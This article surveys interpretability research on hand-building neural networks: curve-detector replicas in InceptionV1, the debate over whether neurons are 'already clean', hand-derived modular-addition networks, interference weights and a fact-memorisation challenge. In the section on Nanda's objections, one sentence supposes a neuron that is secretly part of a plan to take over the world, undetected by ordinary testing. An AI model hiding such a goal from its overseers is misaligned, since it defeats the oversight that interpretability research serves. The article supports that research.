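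At each stage, a neuron for a larger shape has positive weights from neurons for smaller shapes wherever the smaller shape would be tangent to the larger one. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the essay by Olah and colleagues, adds that earlier curves excite a curve neuron if they bend the same way and inhibit it if they bend the opposite way.

A simplified example shows why this works. Take a neuron that should respond to a shallow valley, a line that slopes down, levels out and slopes up again. Its tangents at the left, middle and right are at −30, 0 and 30 degrees. Let the weight from a line detector of angle $\theta$ at position $p$ be

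$$w(p,\theta) = \cos\big(2(\theta - \tau_p)\big)$$

where $\tau_p$ is the tangent of the valley at that position. The 2 is there because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. The weight is 1 for a line along the tangent and −1 for a line at right angles to it. Three pictures then give these totals:

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Total | Activation with a bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
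| Valley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Level straight line | ½ | 1 | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| Hill | −½ | 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |

The toy neuron responds most strongly to its own curve, half as strongly to a straight line and not at all to the opposing curve, much as the real neurons do. This selectivity comes entirely from which line orientation its weights match at each position, as no weight encodes curvature itself.

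The real early curve detectors, in conv2d2 and 3a, respond to curves in their preferred orientation and, more weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The team called this weaker response an echo. The neurons in 3b have no echoes, and inhibition from opposing curves is enough to remove an echo. Suppose one early neuron has an activation of 1 for valleys and 0.3 for hills, and another has the reverse. A later neuron that subtracts the second from the first gets 0.7 for a valley and −0.7 for a hill, and ReLU turns the −0.7 into zero.

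This outline omits some features of the trained network. Layer conv2d2 also contains neurons that respond to several nested curves at once, which the team thought helped later neurons tolerate a range of radii. Other neurons in that layer respond to an edge with short lines sticking out of it, like the teeth of a comb, and the network also uses these to build its later curve detectors. The finished curve detectors respond to small perpendicular lines too. The team offered several explanations without favouring any. The reason might be that many real curves have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the markings on a clock rim. The lines might also help with detecting fur, or simply increase the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. Or the response might have no use of its own and be a by-product of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector.

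### Filling in the weights

The natural curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, far too many to choose one at a time. What made the replica feasible is that the neurons in a family are nearly copies of one another at different angles, a property called rotational equivariance. Once the builder has the weights $w_0$ for one orientation, the weights for a neuron turned by an angle $\psi$ follow:

$$w_\psi(p,\theta) = w_0(R_{-\psi}\,p,\ \theta - \psi)$$

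Here $R_{-\psi}$ rotates the position back by the same angle. The builder rotates the whole template, both where the lines should be and what angles they should have. The line and edge families mostly work the same way, so symmetry reduces how much anyone has to understand by a factor of about 50.

A program can then loop over the angles, so Olah's program could be short. *Curve Circuits* calls the handwritten network an "artificial artificial neural network". According to the article's contribution notes, Olah made the network and Cammarata expanded on it for the article. Olah set the values without looking at those in InceptionV1. The network was not trained afterwards, so gradient descent could not repair a mistake in the explanation.

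The replica covers only shape. The natural curve neurons also draw on families of neurons that handle texture, colour and lighting, and the network adds more elaborate versions of these families from layer to layer. The handwritten detectors lack these families, so they don't tolerate changes of colour and texture the way the originals do.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compared the two sets of neurons by mapping their activations on the same drawn curves, which again varied in radius and orientation. They reported that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across that range.

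### How much the match establishes

If the team had got a sign wrong in the replica's second layer, or put the lines of a curve in the wrong places, the error would have passed through every later layer with nothing to correct it. The last layer detected the right curves, which is good evidence that the outline is complete enough to work. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the same steps. The evidence for that comes mainly from InceptionV1's weights, in which the team had found the same families connected in the same way.

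But the test was easy, because a dark curve on a plain background is about the simplest input a curve detector can get. The team described finding curves in natural photographs as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision, and much of the difficulty comes from shadows, textures and colours, which the replica does not handle. The replica reproduces the geometry of the algorithm but lacks most of the parts that let the original work on, for example, a photograph of a furry animal in poor light.

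The comparison also varied the two properties that the team already knew mattered most. Other findings about the natural neurons would be harder tests of the replica. For example, the rule about tangents doesn't predict the wispy edges of the activation maps, so a replica that follows the rule wouldn't necessarily have them. The comb effect would be an even more useful test, because it could distinguish between the proposed explanations. If perpendicular lines excite a handwritten curve neuron even though nobody wrote that preference in, the effect is a by-product of the wiring.

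The clean-room label also fits only loosely, because Olah, who wrote the replica, had earlier contributed the first understanding of how curve neurons are built from lines and edges. He did not copy the values, but he knew things about the circuit that the written explanation may have left out. A stronger test would be to have a programmer who had never studied InceptionV1 write the replica from the article.

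Finally, the replica's output is a neuron's activation, which other parts of the network use. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, distinguishes such circuits from end-to-end circuits, which run from a network's input to its output. Measuring responses to drawn curves reveals little about how later layers use the curve neurons, or how well those layers could work with the handwritten ones.

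### The missing curve detectors

The team's fourth claim was that the ten neurons cover every orientation, but a circular plot of their preferred orientations showed two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team said that other neurons in the layer, called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors at the missing curve orientations using a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. The list can include a separate direction for each feature even if the layer stores more features than it has neurons. Gorton found directions that matched the known curve neurons, and others that responded to curves at the missing orientations, which she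 checked with the same kind of drawn curves as the 2020 study. The method also split some neurons with several meanings into parts with fewer meanings.

The curve family in 3b extends beyond the ten neurons, so even an exact replica of those ten would reproduce only part of it. The original team had chosen the neurons that were easiest to recognise. A curve whose orientation falls between two neurons' preferred orientations will activate both a little, so a direction that combines the two will look like a detector for the curve in between. The double curve detectors could supply other such directions. Apparent detectors beyond the ten therefore don't establish that InceptionV1 holds further curve detectors in superposition. With or without superposition, a complete replica would have to reproduce how the neurons jointly represent curves, which labels for single neurons leave out.

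### The cat-and-car neuron again

Curve detectors suited this kind of analysis, but the same researchers had also found neurons in InceptionV1 on which it seemed to fail, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. These neurons did much to persuade the field that networks pack unrelated things together. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presented as a working hypothesis, that he and his colleagues had misread these neurons.

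Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face with its ears and the front of a car both have a pointed outline. He had seen the images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common. The new label can be wrong in ways the old one could not, since "cats and cars" only lists what people had observed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. The dobermann is a good test because an animal-face detector should respond to it.

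The other case was the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron must combine the dog neurons in the right proportions to get the car back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this. The circuit was the only one of its kind that the team had shown, and the only one he ever saw. It introduced many readers to superposition, but the evidence was a single diagram, and nobody had checked whether a later neuron recovered the car. Curve detectors, by contrast, had been studied for months and rebuilt by hand.

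Cammarata also found order elsewhere in InceptionV1. In passages from the essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he counts more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Labelling such a neuron with the names of objects will always make it look as if it detects a mixture of them.

Cammarata attributes the remaining disorder in the late layers to weak tools and to the network's design, which overloaded those layers. When the team first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He trained new versions with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The result held over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader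 categories rather than to the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would lead one to expect. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds.

If this is right, much more of an image classifier could be worked out and written by hand, as the curve detectors were, but most of that work has yet to be done. The curve project started with neurons that could already be named. The researchers say they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, but the weights took far longer. The cleanest results also come from redesigned networks. For the original design, Cammarata makes the weaker claim that when he retrains it and follows the least legible neurons, they start responding to neighbouring meanings, which he calls recursive generalisation. His example comes from a language model, where a neuron for "iy"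 came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Most of the public argument was about Cammarata's extension of the claim to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) His earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and some readers took the two figures to mean that researchers had gone from understanding almost no neurons to understanding almost all of them. Mowshowitz objected that the figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times reports that a recount on GPT-2 XL found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase, but "one main meaning" is a looser standard than the earlier project's, and Cammarata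 concedes that the percentage depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, was excited at first but more cautious in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he acknowledged that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about what it means. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of the examples still looked to him like mixtures of meanings.

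The technical companion followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of language-model neurons partly by using them to simulate a neuron's activations and to write new inputs for it. This is closer to the curve work than counting legible neurons is. They concluded that neurons are sparse (few matter at a time), concisely describable and predictable. One model they tested activates only selected blocks of its neurons for each word. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent.

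inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied that measure to 23 open models. Larger models did need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each word or word fragment rose about twentyfold. For anyone hoping to write out a mechanism by hand, the number matters more than the share, because each of those neurons needs its own weights.

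Nanda also argues that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. This worry would apply even if every neuron had a clear label. The example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with a neuron for socks, is also part of a plan to take over the world. Testing the pointed-object neuron on any number of flames, foxes and snail shells would not have revealed its role in the plan.

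## Small arithmetic networks with weights written from a formula

The curve team could compare its replica with InceptionV1 only on a sample of drawn images, but networks that do modular addition can be compared on every possible input. Such a network receives two whole numbers smaller than a fixed number $p$ and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. Clocks do this with $p = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. If $p$ is 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to test. The task is also simple enough for someone to write the weights of a whole network as a formula, without any training.

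### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs for $p = 113$. It soon gave the right answer for every pair in its training data but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

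The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi ka/113$. Frequency 1 places the numbers in order around a circle, and frequency 14 moves fourteen places around the circle for each increase of 1. The network then adds the two angles with the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and its counterpart for sines, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would hardly be enough, since at frequency 1 the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. But the close runners-up differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores for several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. This network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

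To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the formula. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with short expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by 3 per cent, and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that appear in the formula, the sine and cosine of the added angles, the loss fell by 77 per cent. Replacing the final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines also reduced the loss, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. According to the formula, the neurons affect the scores through only ten combinations of activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

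The formula outperformed the parts it replaced, which suggests that most of what it left out was noise. But this falls short of writing a network from scratch, because the researchers fitted the formula's coefficients to the trained network. The replacements also tested what the neurons and scores contain, but not how the attention layer before them produced it, which later researchers disagreed about.

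### Deriving the weights of a whole network

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for every weight in a simpler design. His network has no attention, no biases and a single hidden layer, and each hidden neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU. There are $p$ input positions for the first number and $p$ for the second, with a 1 at the position of the chosen number and zeros elsewhere. A hidden neuron's total is therefore the sum of just two weights, one for $a$ and one for $b$. For a neuron with frequency $k$, Gromov sets the weight for $a$ to $\cos A$, the weight for $b$ to $\cos B$ and the output weight for answer $c$ to $\cos C$, where

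$$A = \frac{2\pi ka}{p} + \varphi_1, \qquad B = \frac{2\pi kb}{p} + \varphi_2, \qquad C = \frac{2\pi kc}{p} + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$$

The phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are random shifts, drawn afresh for each neuron. The output phase has to be their sum.

Squaring the total gives

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = \cos^2 A + \cos^2 B + 2\cos A\cos B$$

Only the cross term, $2\cos A\cos B$, combines the two numbers. It equals $\cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$. Multiplying the first of these by the output weight gives

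$$\cos(A+B)\cos C = \tfrac12\cos(A+B-C) + \tfrac12\cos(A+B+C)$$

The phases cancel in $A+B-C$, leaving $\tfrac12\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. Every neuron with frequency $k$ adds this same amount to the score of answer $c$. All the other terms, including those from the two squares, still contain a random phase, so they are positive in some neurons and negative in others and largely cancel when there are many.

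With $p = 5$ there are two frequencies, since 3 and 4 give the same cosines as 2 and 1. If the network has to add 3 and 4, the right answer is 2, and the cosines are:

| Answer $c$ | $a+b-c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

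The sum is 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one, whichever two numbers the network adds. For any odd $p$, the sum over all the frequencies is $(p-1)/2$ for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

Choosing the phases instead of drawing them at random can make the unwanted terms cancel exactly. For $p = 5$, seven neurons per frequency are enough, with $\varphi_1 = 2\pi m/7$ and $\varphi_2 = 6\pi m/7$ for $m = 0, 1, \dots, 6$. The seven phases in each unwanted term are then spaced evenly around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The 14-neuron network gives the right answer a score of 7 and each wrong answer −1.75.

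Networks with random phases need more neurons. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built networks from Gromov's formula for $p = 97$ and averaged their accuracy over 40 random draws. With squared activations, the networks answered 62 per cent of pairs correctly with 32 neurons, 96 per cent with 64 and essentially all of them with 192. The same weights work with ReLU but need more neurons, reaching 37 per cent with 64 and 99.99 per cent with 512. Gromov had observed that the weights worked with ReLU but could not prove it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has since proved that the accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of neurons grows.

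The derivation also shows how to build networks for other tasks. Replacing $a$ and $b$ with $a^2$ and $b^2$ in the input weights gives a network that computes $a^2 + b^2$ with perfect accuracy. For $(a+b)^2$, the network built from Gromov's formula got only about half the answers right. Most squares in modular arithmetic have two square roots, and his output weights allow for only one, whereas a trained network responded to both. He found no formula for multiplication, although a network with the same design can learn it.

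### How closely trained weights follow the formula

Gromov also trained networks of this design and compared their weights with his own. The trained weights were periodic at the frequencies he had predicted. The output phases were close to the sum of the two input phases, especially in networks trained with AdamW, a refined version of gradient descent. Trained networks needed fewer neurons to reach perfect accuracy than networks built from the formula, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random phases.

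*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described that adjustment in networks of 512 ReLU neurons trained on every pair for $p = 23$. Cosines fitted the learned weights almost perfectly. The phases within each frequency were spread nearly evenly around the circle, much like the chosen phases in the 14-neuron example. The pattern also appears when addition is only part of the task. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model was trained on a compositional arithmetic task, and one neuron's responses to all pairs of numbers closely matched Gromov's prediction for frequency 11.

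A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), gives a mathematical reason to expect cosines. It concerns the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of a wrong one. Among networks with squared activations and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, any network with the largest possible margin must have cosine weights, obey the rule about phases and use every frequency. Requiring the largest margin as well as correct answers therefore comes close to singling out one mechanism, which simplicity and sparsity failed to do for the XOR networks. However, the theorem assumes a non-standard way of limiting the size of the weights and doesn't cover ReLU.

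With ReLU, trained weights do not always match the formula. Swaroop trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on 30 per cent of the pairs for $p = 97$ and found input weights close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value with intermediate values only near the switch. The frequencies and phases still followed Gromov's rule. In hand-built ReLU networks with 128 neurons, square waves gave 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for cosines. Swaroop's value of $p$, number of neurons and share of the data all differed from those of He's group, so it is unclear which of these accounts for the different shapes.

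Swaroop then replaced all the weights of each trained network with ideal waves that kept only its frequencies and phases. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.98 per cent for the original networks, 99.92 per cent with square input waves and 99.96 per cent with cosines. Cosines did slightly better than square waves even though the trained weights were square, so judging the explanation by accuracy alone would have led to the wrong shape.

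The same replacement had a much larger effect on networks trained with wrong answers for 30 per cent of the examples. These networks answered 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but 95.8 per cent with ideal square input waves. The weights evidently contained the frequencies and phases for addition. The idealised network is still a poor replica, because it gets almost every unseen pair right and the trained network gets almost none right. It omits whatever the trained network learned from the wrong labels, which a formula for addition could not supply.

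### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained on the same task, with $p = 59$. One learned how much attention weight to give each number, while the other used fixed, equal weights. Both networks answered every pair correctly and placed the numbers on circles, but other measurements suggested that they used different algorithms.

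Zhong and colleagues found that the network with learned attention uses the algorithm Nanda's team had discovered, which Zhong's team called the Clock. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. The network with fixed attention can't multiply this way, and it uses what Zhong's team called the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

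The Pizza algorithm is easiest to follow on a clock face. The midpoint between 6 and 7 is near the rim, at 195 degrees clockwise from the top. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is near the centre, on the opposite side, at 15 degrees. Both pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees (after subtracting a full turn from 390), which is the position of 1 o'clock. A network can double an angle $t$ approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for answer $c$ is then approximately

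$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

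Zhong and colleagues tested the Clock and Pizza accounts in three ways. In one test, they slightly changed the representation of each number in turn and compared the effects on the scores. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two representations matters, so both changes should have the same effect, while in the Clock the effect of changing one representation depends on the other number. The similarity between the two effects was 99.37 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33.36 per cent in the other network.

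They also checked how far the right answer's score depends on $a-b$. Their measure, called distance irrelevance, divides the score's typical spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. It is low when the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The values were 0.17 and 0.85.

Finally, they cut the representations in the network with fixed attention down to a single circle and compared the resulting scores with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock. The edit also reduced accuracy to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza account predicts. When they made the same edit to the network with learned attention, its accuracy did not depend on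 $a-b$.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention anywhere between fully fixed and fully learned. As the learned share grew, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. These results cover only networks that place numbers on circles, which 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers did. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study.

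### Whether one algorithm covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

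A prime $p$ such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the networks would have to use an approximate version. Each neuron is active when the right answer falls within a group of numbers close together on the circle for its frequency. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. The researchers trained networks with one to four layers and replaced their neurons with fitted sine waves, which left accuracy unchanged in most settings. They could not explain why networks that learn their own representations of the numbers settle on a few frequencies, even though the simplest networks use all of them.

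In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two from Zhong's study, and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In both of Zhong's designs, the two numbers were mostly equal or close on the neuron's circle. This implies that a neuron uses nearly the same phase for both numbers, which produces midpoints, as in the Pizza. They also found the Pizza's disc of midpoints in the neurons of the Clock network that Zhong's group had published. Zhong's two measurements did not always separate the designs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the measurements mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases differ.

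Gromov's formula shows why that is plausible. If $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2$ in every neuron, two more terms lose their random phase, and the average contribution of a neuron becomes

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

This is the Pizza's score with a square instead of the absolute value. When the phases are independent, the first factor averages out and leaves the Clock's score. A network without attention can therefore score like either algorithm, depending only on its phases. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses distance irrelevance and reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for its own networks, well inside the Clock's range. By this reasoning, such values show that the scores hardly depend on $a-b$, but not that the networks add angles the way Nanda's team described.

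However, the differences between the two designs were statistically significant, though small, in the main comparison, and some neurons in the networks with learned attention already respond to the sum $a+b$. The shared template is also less useful to a builder than the detailed accounts. It doesn't specify the phases, so a builder can't use it to predict whether a network will give weak scores to numbers on opposite sides of a circle, which they need to know to replicate a particular network.

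### A perfect score on the wrong comparison

In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper posted a challenge using a small transformer that labels pairs of whole numbers as true or false. Participants had to work out the secret labelling function it was trained on. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover the function from the network, because it seemed to label each pair based on nearby examples instead of following a coherent algorithm. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with a qualification.

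A later solver, who by then had the labelling function, disagreed. If the function is drawn as a grid with a row for each first number, each row is all true, all false, or switches between them once or twice. The solver proposed that the network looks up a pattern for the row and then compares the second number, $y$, with one or two cut-off points. In row 30, for example, the label changes from false to true between $y = 20$ and $y = 21$. Two neurons could produce this change, one with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 20.5)$ that raises the score for true and one with $\mathrm{ReLU}(20.5 - y)$ that raises the score for false.

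The trained network provided some evidence for this. The solver deliberately picked four of its 1,024 neurons, and these reproduced the network's labels in 98.7 per cent of cases with the rest of that layer switched off. After the attention layer, a simple classifier could recover the first number every time but the second only 78 per cent of the time. That fits a network that represents the row clearly but the position along it only roughly.

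At a hackathon, the solver then wrote a program that set a transformer's weights according to this account, and that transformer matched the labelling function perfectly. The solver acknowledged doing no other independent validation, and so could not be certain that the trained network worked this way.

The match is weak evidence about the trained network because the solver compared the hand-built transformer with the labelling function rather than with the trained network. The trained network mislabels some inputs, mostly in rows where the label switches twice, and a transformer that reproduces the labelling function perfectly must disagree with it on those inputs. The construction would also have succeeded whatever the trained network was doing, because row patterns with cut-offs can represent any grid whose rows switch at most twice. A replica with a blurred second number would be a better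 test, since it should make the same mistakes as the trained network. Casper found the case for the proposed structure compelling, but still wanted to know why the errors clustered near the curved boundaries between true and false.

### How much an explanation may leave out

In the arithmetic networks, researchers could remove whatever the formula didn't cover with little or no harm to performance. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the scores at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. In Swaroop's networks trained on correct labels, switching off the neurons without a clear frequency changed accuracy by 0.0004 on average. Anyone who wants to write part of a language model from a formula needs to know whether the parts the formula leaves out can also be removed safely.

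If models store features in superposition, some of the connections between features should be by-products of that storage. In the toy model with three features in two neurons, for example, the features are connected only because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in 2026, looks for such connections in a real transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. It defines interference weights as connections between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

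To find them, the researchers rewrote the model in terms of the direct effects of words, positions and features on one another and on the output. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights. They rated each by how much it changes the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and, in some cases, by how much worse the predictions become without it (its helpfulness).

One example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in fragments. After the fragment "IN", the correct next fragment is "E", but the largest direct connection from "IN" is to the output "utions". That fragment never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects the predictions, it makes them worse. It usually has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

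A researcher who assumed that the largest weights showed what the model was meant to do would therefore have been wrong in this case. For a feature for Chinese text, however, the largest weights were helpful. Size alone does not reliably show which weights an explanation has to include.

Effectiveness is a better guide to which virtual weights can be removed. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next fragment by about 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by about 10 per cent. Even then, roughly 50 million connections remain, many times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers estimate that the helpful connections alone outnumber those parameters, and they suspect that a better choice of features would reduce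 the number of connections.

The researchers measured these effects on ordinary training text, where other connections outweigh the one from "IN" to "utions". On an unusual input, those other connections might not contribute, and a replica without the "IN" to "utions" connection could then fail to reproduce the model's mistake.

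## Writing weights that memorise facts

Modular addition follows a rule, so a short formula can set thousands of weights, but much of the information a language model stores can't be derived from a rule. An athlete's name doesn't imply their sport, for example, so the network has to store the answer in its weights. In mid-2026 two interpretability researchers posted a challenge on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Participants write a program that sets the weights of a small network so that it memorises a list of random facts. The aim is to store as many facts as a trained network of the same size, without training.

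### The rules and the reason for them

Each fact links two input tokens (words or fragments of words) to a label. A program draws the token pairs at random and shares out the labels as evenly as possible, so the network has no pattern to exploit and can only memorise. The network has stored a fact if it gives the correct label the highest score.

The researchers began with a one-layer transformer and trained versions of it with each component switched on or off. The layer of neurons mattered most, increasing the number of facts learned by 60 to 373 per cent. Attention seemed only to add the two tokens' representations together, and networks that added them directly usually learned more facts. The researchers therefore reduced the design to a table of input weights for each token position, one layer of ReLU neurons and a table of output weights. They also kept the number of neurons below the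 number of possible input tokens, because otherwise the task has an easy solution.

They call the challenge a benchmark for understanding because people who understand how a network stores facts should be able to store facts in one without gradient descent. Asking "how would I do this?" can also suggest what to look for in a trained network. More broadly, they want to be less confused by the weights of language models, and especially to tell which part holds memorised facts.

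The rules exclude gradient descent and every other general-purpose optimiser, because the program should show how the facts get stored. A program that ran gradient descent would match the trained network's capacity without showing this. Participants may use formulas, greedy step-by-step procedures and combinatorial designs, and may tune a few settings. They may also use ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear formula to data. This blurs the boundary a little, because ridge regression also minimises an error, though it does so in a single calculation.

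In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), Boris the Brave had already applied this standard to a network that memorised a random table of bits. The trained network stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best handmade construction stored 1.58, so Boris the Brave concluded that the trained network's method was still not fully explained.

### Storing a label as silence

The researchers' own entry gives each label a set of neurons. The sets overlap, because a realistic network has fewer neurons than labels, but no two labels have the same set.

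The researchers' program makes a label's neurons inactive for that label's facts and tries to keep as many other neurons as possible active. The reverse, making only the label's own neurons active, is impossible for most lists of facts because neurons only add up their inputs. If some of the other neurons could be active too, a wrong label with a few very active neurons could outscore the right one. Making the label's neurons inactive avoids this problem because inactive ReLU neurons all have the same activation, exactly zero.

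For each neuron, the program does the following:

1. It lists every fact whose label uses the neuron.
2. It gives a weight of −1 to the first tokens that occur most often in the list, and does the same for the second tokens.
3. If a listed fact still has no token with a weight of −1, it gives both of that fact's tokens a weight of 0.
4. It gives all remaining tokens a weight of 1.

The total for a listed fact is then either 0 + 0 or −1 plus at most 1, so the neuron stays inactive. Many other facts consist of two tokens that each have a weight of 1, which makes the neuron active. The program then sets the output weight from each neuron to each of its labels to −2 and all other output weights to 0. The correct label scores 0, and any label with an active neuron scores less.

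A small example needs four facts. Let "Ann tea" and "Bob jam" have the label Monday, and let "Ann jam" and "Bob tea" have the label Friday. A single neuron is not enough for Monday. The totals for the two Monday facts add up to the same number as the totals for the two Friday facts, because each sum contains every token's weight once. If neither Monday total is positive, the Friday totals can't both be positive. With two neurons for each label, these weights work:

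| Neuron | Label | Ann | Bob | tea | jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Monday | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Friday | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Friday | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

| Fact | Activations of neurons 1 to 4 | Monday's score | Friday's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann tea | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bob jam | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Ann jam | 2, 0, 0, 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Bob tea | 0, 2, 0, 0 | −4 | 0 |

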